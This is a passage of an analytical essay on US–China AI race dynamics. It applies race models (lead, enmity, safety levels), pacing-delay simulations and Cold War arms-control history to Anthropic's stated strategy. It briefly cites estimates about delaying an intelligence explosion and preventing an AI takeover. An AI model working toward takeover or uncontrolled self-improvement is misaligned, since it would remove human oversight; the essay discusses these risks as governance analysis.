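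Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The lead is the difference between their capabilities. If both took full precautions, the more capable team would win. But the trailing team could overtake it by cutting safety by slightly more than the lead. The leader could then cut its safety a little to get back in front, the trailing team could cut again, and so on.

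The trailing team will stop when winning is no longer worth the added risk. Call the leader's safety *s*. If the trailing team lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − enmity) × *s*, since the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − enmity to the trailing team. To win, the trailing team has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − lead, and its expected value is then about *s* − lead. It gains by overtaking only if

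*s* − lead > (1 − enmity) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ enmity.

So the cutting continues until the leader's safety has fallen to the lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions and still win, so its safety stays at the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams that know each other's capabilities.

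For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The trailing team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.6), so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader then increases its lead to 0.4 by restricting its rival's supplies, but the rival comes to fear its victory more and enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.5. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to 50 percent even though the lead is larger.

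The winner's safety for some other combinations is:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Anthropic can cite the table's columns, where a larger lead never makes the winner less safe and usually makes it safer, while its critics can cite the rows, where more enmity always means less safety. But most real policies change both the lead and the enmity. Below the cap, a policy that increases both makes the winner safer only if the lead grows by a greater proportion than enmity does. In the example, the lead grew by only a third while enmity grew by 60 percent.

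The critics' remedies have the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology would probably also shrink the lead. If it cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, safety would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but if enmity fell only to 0.4, safety would drop to 0.5.

Only the trailing team's enmity affects the result, because the leader prefers to win whatever it thinks of its rival. If the United States leads, the relevant enmity is how bad the Chinese government thinks an American victory would be. American dislike of the Communist Party matters only if it changes that judgement. Amodei's wish for AI that could weaken autocracies from the inside would presumably make an American victory look worse to Chinese officials, but his hope that China will share in AI's medical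 benefits might make it look better if they believed him.

The model assumes that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader has no reason to use its lead for anything except precautions. A real leader might use part of its lead to go faster, so the model may overstate how cautious the leader would be.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. In one version each team knows only its own capability, and in another it doesn't know even that. They find that the danger is lowest in the second version. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows it can't take many precautions without losing its lead. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities that can differ by up to 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if the teams know neither capability, 33 percent if each knows only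 its own, and 42 percent if both are public.

Despite this "curse of too much information," public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the example with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams racing alone. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against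 one.

In the real race, information about models is partly public and partly private. Chinese companies can test any model that American companies release, but they can't see unreleased ones.

### Luck, and how a bitter rival behaves

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more capable team always wins when capabilities are public. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the teams with two states and adds luck. It varies how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, a state that is somewhat behind may still make the breakthrough first.

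They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little can improve a state's chances a lot. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is safer than private information in most races. This partly reverses the 2013 result, which comes from a race that is as decisive as possible.

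Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less so when developers have to search for ideas that work. If more compute reliably produces better models, as Anthropic argues, the race is probably fairly decisive, and finding out that the two countries were nearly level could be dangerous. But if the next large advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, openness looks safer.

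In one version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can have an accident.

Hostility can change whether a larger lead is good for safety. In the 2013 model, enmity makes a lead less useful but never harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a later model by Stafford and others, in which states keep making choices as the race goes on. In that model, a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A bitterly hostile one may gamble on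 the technology while still behind.

Nobody has measured whether relations between the United States and China are moderately or very hostile. If they are only moderately hostile, the later work supports Anthropic's wish to keep China well behind, but if they are very hostile, the same policy could encourage the gamble that Anthropic fears.

### Races in which the rivals can make a deal

The two-team model can't represent an agreement, because each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race ends. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a longer race in which the leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the trailing state doesn't pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

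Stafford and Trager find that regular payments to keep the trailing state out of the race face the commitment problem, because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying. Paying everything at the start also fails, because the trailing state can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the trailing state close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, and this threat deters the leader from breaking it. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

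Whether two competitors can avoid a race depends partly on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a rival that is far behind not to compete. If ordinary advances are valuable and much depends on being first, the two can avoid a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. When the gap is too large, the leader has no need to make a deal.

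American and Chinese officials both talk as though the benefits and the stakes were high. In that case, Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months might be too large for this kind of bargain, though the model's limit isn't expressed in months. The bargain also requires the United States to share technology with China, whereas Amodei wants to keep export controls and stop distillation. Chinese companies already get some American know-how through distillation, without promising any restraint in return.

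Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from Amodei's September essay and ask when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each firm continuously chooses its speed, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because capabilities that are already too advanced stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

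When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because each would rather slow down and survive. In between, each firm races if it expects the other to race, but both can slow down if each expects the other to do so. Each firm's threat to return to full speed can then give the other a reason to stay slow. Patience, greater danger and faster safety research all favour slowing down, but even safety research that moves almost as fast as AI development doesn't rule out a race.

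If the United States and China are in the middle range, each government's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. An American official who declares that China will never slow down could make racing more likely by persuading each government that the other will race, even if neither becomes more hostile. Better evidence of danger would help by moving both governments towards the range where only pacing makes sense, which fits what Amodei told ChinaTalk about the need for compelling evidence.

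The leader's behavior in the model fits Anthropic's position less well. In the pacing outcome, the firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits, even if its rival catches up. Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead, so that China never overtakes them. The difference arises partly because a firm in the model loses only some profit when a rival catches up. A government that feared military domination would be more reluctant to wait.

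Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, because the longer a firm can keep an advance secret, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that model can't change speed later in response to each other's choices. When they can, information lets them punish cheating, which discourages it. Openness is therefore more useful when rivals are trying to restrain each other than when they are simply racing.

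### How much time the United States could buy alone

Using a lead for caution helps only if slowing down gains a useful amount of time. The AI Futures Project has simulated the waiting periods that Amodei proposed in Part 2. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on itself would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

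These figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, the simulation also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A real law would probably start later and cover less.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model and looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

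*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has also delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

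Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect. The simulation also covers only the training delay, and Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could help far more than postponing dangerous capabilities by three days.

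A stronger measure would limit how much of their compute companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement, by a year. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way before the cap. They expect that a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

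Most estimates put the American lead at two to seven months, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. The 14-day wait would be the easiest for the United States to adopt alone because it fits within any of these figures, but it would also give the least time to reduce the risks. The 60-to-90-day wait might use up most or all of the lead. The compute cap would use up more than the lead on most estimates, and Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years.

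Putting these figures into the two-team formula gives a rough estimate of how safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose full precautions would take two years and enmity is 0.5. A five-month lead is about 0.21 of the time needed, which gives a safety level of 0.42, while a two-year lead would allow full safety. If full precautions took five years, the same leads would give safety levels of 0.17 and 0.8. On these assumptions a much larger lead would help a great deal, as Anthropic says, but it would not be enough by itself if precautions took as long as Lifland expects. If getting the larger lead also raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level in the five-year case would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

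All these comparisons may exaggerate how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead, because they subtract a month from it for every month of American delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced work to steal. If China slowed by half as much as the United States, for example, a four-month American delay would shorten the lead by only two months.

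Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead over China is better measured in compute than in months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers a more durable advantage than slightly better models. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. It could therefore give up some of its lead for safety work and later match China's pace with only part of its compute. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

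This is probably the best answer to the worry that the lead is too short to give up. It depends on the export controls continuing to work, which gives Anthropic another reason to defend them. But the United States could still extend its lead whenever it chose, and a Chinese government that understood this might fear an American victory more.

### Rival companies and politics at home

The two-team formula uses the lead over the next team, whatever its country. The company closest behind Anthropic is usually American. Suppose Anthropic's lead over an American competitor is 0.1 and that competitor's enmity is 0.25, while its lead over a Chinese company is 0.4 and that company's enmity is 0.8. The American competitor will start cutting corners if Anthropic's safety goes above 0.4, and the Chinese company will if it goes above 0.5. The American competitor therefore limits Anthropic's safety to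 0.4, and chip controls that doubled Anthropic's lead over the Chinese company would not change that limit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and others that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. The lead over China would matter again under a law that bound every American company, like the one Amodei proposes.

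The international models mostly treat each country as one player that chooses how careful to be. But in the United States, companies, Congress and the president would all have a say in whether to use a lead to work on safety. Chinese officials and researchers also want different things, and their government has to choose among their views. A model that gives China's enmity one fixed value leaves out any effect American actions have on those disagreements.

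### Enmity that changes during the race

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed while the teams choose their level of safety. In practice, each government learns about the other from chip controls, the pace of development and public statements. The effect of a new restriction can be modeled by raising enmity in the formula, but the formula can't predict how much enmity the restriction would create.

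*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behaved in the same way, visible American restraint might encourage some restraint in China, but keeping China far behind would make it more willing to take risks. Governments have advisers, rules and much more to lose than players in an experiment, so they may respond less strongly to a rival's restraint or to being behind.

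## Cold War agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, sometimes from very unequal positions and sometimes while denouncing each other in public. If a large lead brings a rival to the table, as Anthropic claims, agreements should have come more easily while the Americans were far ahead. If hostile language keeps a rival away, agreements should have been rare when the language was worst. These are the main cases:

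| Negotiation | Nuclear balance | Public language | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US monopoly | Wartime alliance breaking down | International ownership and inspection | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | US well ahead | Softer after the Cuban crisis | None needed | Signed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | US well ahead | Softer after the Cuban crisis | Each side's own instruments | Signed |
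| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Détente | Satellites and other national means | Signed |
| Talks on missiles in Europe, 1981–83 | Parity overall, Soviet lead in Europe | Very hostile | Not settled | Collapsed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Parity overall | Much warmer | On-site inspection | Signed |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had no more than a handful. That March, the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed giving the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* explains that the new Atomic Development Authority would have been the technology's sole owner and promoted its peaceful use.

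The report found "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and similar police methods, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. As Los Alamos National Laboratory summarises the argument, a body that only policed others would know too little to recognise new threats. The body would itself have to be among the leaders in the field.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb project before then. Moscow proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that the two sides settle the controls afterwards. Neither government would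 go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The American monopoly made this quarrel over the order of steps much worse, because whoever moved first stood to lose so much. This was the same commitment problem, with a bigger gap than Anthropic hopes for in AI. But a more generous plan might have failed too. Greiner writes in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that Stalin was already hurrying his bomb project because he expected another world war within 20 or 30 years. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. The case therefore shows that even a monopoly may not be enough to get a deal, but it can't show that the monopoly prevented one.

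### The hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union signed no bilateral agreement on the dangers of nuclear weapons during the next 17 years of American superiority. They then signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both suggested better communications in 1962, but as part of rival plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not negotiate its proposal separately from the rest of its plan. In October, the Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Two months later, the United States proposed several measures that governments could adopt one at a time. In June 1963, negotiators signed an agreement on one of them, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

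The terms of the hotline agreement were modest and exact. A telegraph cable would run from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government would write in its own language and supply the other with four sets of teleprinters for that language. The agreement needed no inspections, since either side would notice if the line stopped working. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of its fleet, and again during the war of 1973.

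A hotline gives both sides the same thing regardless of which is stronger, so a hotline agreement is poor evidence for or against superiority. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 is the same kind of agreement.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The test ban is a better case, because the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet territory and the Soviet government refused. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents.

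In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nuclear explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped testing while they negotiated over a test ban. But a small underground test could look like an earthquake on seismic instruments, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of a quick deal. Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin, and by the end of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons.

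By then the two sides seemed to be only a few inspections a year apart. The Americans had started at 20 and thought eight to ten would deter cheating, but Kennedy would consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. But they also hadn't agreed on how an inspection would work, and Khrushchev disliked the idea of inspections altogether. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

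This is evidence against the view that a lead helps rivals reach agreements. The weaker side had an extra reason to keep inspectors out, because they might reveal how weak it was. Some officials in Washington also opposed a test ban for the sake of superiority. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disagreed because he thought the country would face greater risks without a treaty than with one.

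The negotiators eventually avoided the problem of inspections by leaving underground tests legal. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Arms Control Association notes that this ban needed no inspections. The final talks in Moscow took 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Language seems to have mattered here. Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban outright until late that spring. On 10 June Kennedy gave a speech at American University that called for less hostility and a new effort on a test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt and let the Soviet press print it. Burr and Montford write that the speech and secret messages between the leaders "broke the ice".

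Kennedy's tone was only one of several changes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, describing Kennedy as "a steely cold warrior" who became passionately devoted to arms control after the crisis. That fits Amodei's view that two superpowers will hold back only when they have compelling evidence of danger.

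The other change was in China, which was working on its own bomb and quarrelling with Moscow. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop its programme. He told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but Harriman thought he wanted the treaty to isolate China. Chinese leaders saw this and refused to sign. China's first experience of nuclear arms control was therefore as its target, which American negotiators may need to remember when they cite the Cold War as a good precedent.

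The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric nuclear testing by the United States and the Soviet Union, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But it hardly slowed the arms race. Testing moved underground and became routine, as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had required in return for supporting the treaty.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Greiner reports that the Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964 concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that the United States must never again humiliate them with a stronger nuclear force. They built missiles as fast as they could, and by the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal.

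In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Limiting defences removed a reason to build more missiles, since a country whose counterattack could be blocked would need more of them to get through. The second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 2,400 launchers and the United States with about 1,700, but the United States had more warheads and bombers.

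Neither agreement allowed inspectors. Each country watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

Parity probably made these terms easier to accept, because a freeze didn't lock either country into second place. In 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences, but Kosygin refused. The Soviet Union then had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. Five years later it accepted almost exactly the limits Kosygin had refused. But satellites had also improved a great deal by then, so the means of checking an agreement arrived at about the same time as parity. It isn't possible to tell from one case which mattered more.

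The two governments kept competing throughout. Weeks before the signing, Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev still received him in Moscow. According to Greiner, Nixon and Kissinger saw détente, the easing of tension in those years, as a subtle way to contain the Soviet Union, while the Soviets took every chance to gain ground in the Third World. The launcher freeze didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands.

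### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO (1979) responded by deciding to put 572 American missiles in Europe (108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles) and to have the United States offer talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. Any limits had to be equal and verifiable.

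NATO was behind in this class of weapon. In its communiqué, the alliance conceded parity in long-range missiles and complained of Soviet superiority in Europe, where NATO had no comparable land-based missiles. The deployment was meant to close this gap. Brookings (2016) describes the deployment as leverage for the talks or, if they failed, a permanent way to close it.

NATO's dual-track decision at first made relations worse. Some people in Moscow called it the "last drop" that left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*. Talks began in late 1981. Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its SS-20s and NATO would deploy none of its new missiles. In July 1982 the two negotiators privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe and no Pershing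 IIs, but Moscow rejected it. NATO's first missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years (Department of State, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). They destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

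The treaty's verification rules were far stricter than any before them. They allowed five types of on-site inspection, the first in any arms agreement between the two countries. American inspectors watched the destruction of the Soviet missiles, and Soviet inspectors kept a permanent post at a plant in Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that violated it.

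### Did the deployment force the deal?

Kieninger, a historian who has studied the papers of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, makes the case that it did. Shultz believed that an arms build-up had to come first because Soviet leaders saw no need to give up missiles that NATO couldn't match. They were betting that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment, and when the protests failed, they lost their best reason to wait. Shultz called this "the Pershing moment" and considered it a turning point in the Cold War.

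Soviet testimony partly supports him. In an article published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Gorbachev told an interviewer that the Pershing II, a few minutes' flight from Moscow, was "like holding a gun to our head". He also regretted deploying the SS-20s. Many Soviet officers accepted the treaty because it removed the Pershings. The final terms were close to the zero option that Moscow had refused in 1981, when the United States had no such missiles in Europe to trade.

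The timing is a problem for this account. After the missiles arrived, the Soviet Union left the talks and announced more missiles of its own. It made no large concession until Gorbachev took power after three ailing leaders, and it separated these missiles from its other demands only in February 1987, more than three years after the deployment began.

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* attributes the change mainly to events in Moscow. Soviet military planners had realised by the mid-1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe, though party doctrine kept them from admitting it. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race because he thought it was dangerous and ruinous for the economy. His meetings with Reagan persuaded him that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

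At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the zero option in substance but tied it to limits on Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. He dropped that condition after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that he needed a quick success if he wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was still in office. The Soviet government then offered inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the Americans were willing to accept on their own soil.

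Gorbachev also gave up a new missile, the Oka, although the Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. He and his foreign minister agreed to this with Shultz while the chief of the general staff, who would normally have attended, was absent. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Oka missiles. Officers called the concession a crime, and it's hard to imagine any of Gorbachev's predecessors making it.

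The historian Archie Brown, in *The Human Factor*, rejects the popular view that Western strength left Moscow no alternative. He pointed out to Gerber in *The best books on The Cold War* that the United States was clearly stronger from the late 1940s to the 1960s, yet communism kept expanding. That leaves unexplained why Moscow would concede at parity what it had refused when it was weaker. Brown thinks any other likely Soviet leader would have answered Reagan's build-up with more military spending.

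A supporter of Shultz could reply that warheads are the wrong measure. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was falling behind in wealth and technology, which is a closer parallel to the lead Anthropic wants than missile counts are. Brown argues that the Soviet economy was lagging but not in crisis, and that the system could have kept going for decades. He adds that Gorbachev put political reform well ahead of economic reform, which would be odd if the economy was his main problem. That seems a fair objection to the idea that decline forced the change, but decline may still have been one of Gorbachev's reasons, as Savranskaya and Blanton's account suggests.

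The treaty probably required both the Pershing missiles and Gorbachev. Without the Pershings, the United States would have had little to offer in return for the SS-20s. But the Pershings had led to a Soviet walkout before Gorbachev, who wanted to end the contest, came to power. Washington's reluctance also limited the result. Gorbachev proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by a quarter, but quarrels inside the Reagan administration kept it from taking up many such offers, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

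The unequal cuts later hurt Gorbachev's reputation. Brown says that some Russian writers now call him a traitor. If Chinese officials believe that arms control helped to defeat the Soviet Union, as McGuire reported, they can cite the INF Treaty as evidence.

### Hostile words and quiet diplomacy

Harsh public language didn't prevent agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". A month earlier he had spent two hours in private with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and a month later Shultz was proposing new consulates and a renewed cultural agreement. In 1984 the two governments agreed to modernise the hotline, although they weren't holding talks on missiles in Europe at the time. Reagan later stood at the Berlin Wall and demanded that Gorbachev tear it down, and six months after that the two leaders signed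 a major agreement, the INF Treaty.

The language may still have done harm. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence "backfired", because Soviet leaders prepared for a long confrontation. In Greiner's account of 1983, American aircraft kept probing Soviet air defences. In September, after one such flight, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they had taken for a spy plane, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five American missiles on their way. In November some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The military probing was probably more dangerous than the speeches, but each made the other look more threatening.

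Brown, discussing Robert English's study of Soviet reformers, says that Western culture and contacts with Western intellectuals influenced them, and that "strident anti-Soviet rhetoric" influenced them least. Frank criticism in private could have more effect. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev in person how threatening Soviet forces looked to Western Europeans who remembered the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Savranskaya and Blanton write that this moved him and that he repeated it in Politburo discussions.

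Amodei's harsher passages about China are closer to Reagan's speeches than to Thatcher's conversation. Reagan's record suggests that such language doesn't have to prevent an agreement. But as president, Reagan could also meet Dobrynin in private and offer him something, which an AI executive can't do.

### Scientists who kept talking

Amodei thought in 2025 that any opening with China was most likely to come through contacts between researchers. The Cold War model for this is Pugwash, a series of private conferences named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. The scientists attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas their governments hadn't approved.

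In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, which might have reduced the need for foreign inspectors. The idea reached the test-ban talks, and Khrushchev offered to accept three stations that December. The talks still didn't produce a comprehensive ban, because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections.

The meetings may have had more effect on missile defence. From 1964 American participants argued that defences would only speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues found this strange at first, but many came to agree, and some of them advised their government. Pugwash may deserve only part of the credit, though. Kosygin still rejected the argument in 1967, and by 1972 both governments had practical reasons to avoid paying for defences that might not work.

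Scientists helped again in the 1980s. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev told Gorbachev that Reagan's space defences weren't technically feasible, which made it easier for him to stop treating them as an obstacle. In 1986 Velikhov's academy let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, years before the government accepted official monitors there. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from exile, called in early 1987 for a separate deal on missiles in Europe. One historian credits his speech with breaking the deadlock, but Savranskaya and Blanton, drawing on internal documents, give more weight to Yakovlev and other insiders.

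In each of these cases, the scientists supplied an argument or a method that had an effect only when a leader already wanted one. Private meetings with Chinese researchers could be useful in the same way, well before either government is ready to sign anything. They take few resources and don't require a lead in AI.

### Superiority against parity

Taken at face value, the record is evidence against the idea that a large lead is the best condition for agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union reached no agreement in 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly. When it had clear superiority, they agreed to a telegraph line and a test ban that let both sides keep testing underground. They agreed to limit missiles when they were near parity, which was also when they signed the only treaty of the four that required weapons to be destroyed under inspection.

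But a handful of cases can't settle the matter. Parity came late in the Cold War, after spy satellites, the Cuban Missile Crisis and decades in which officials had learned to negotiate with each other. Any of these could explain the pattern. Parity also wasn't enough by itself. The US Senate never approved the second SALT treaty, which the two countries signed in 1979, and the Soviets walked out of arms talks in 1983. We also can't know whether the two countries would have signed the 1987 treaty under a different Soviet leader.

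The Cold War cases are good evidence that rivals can make agreements that serve both sides, even while arming against each other, fighting each other's allies and predicting each other's downfall. Anthropic therefore doesn't contradict itself merely by wanting both to compete and to cooperate with China. But the Cold War gives little reason to think that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make cooperation more likely.

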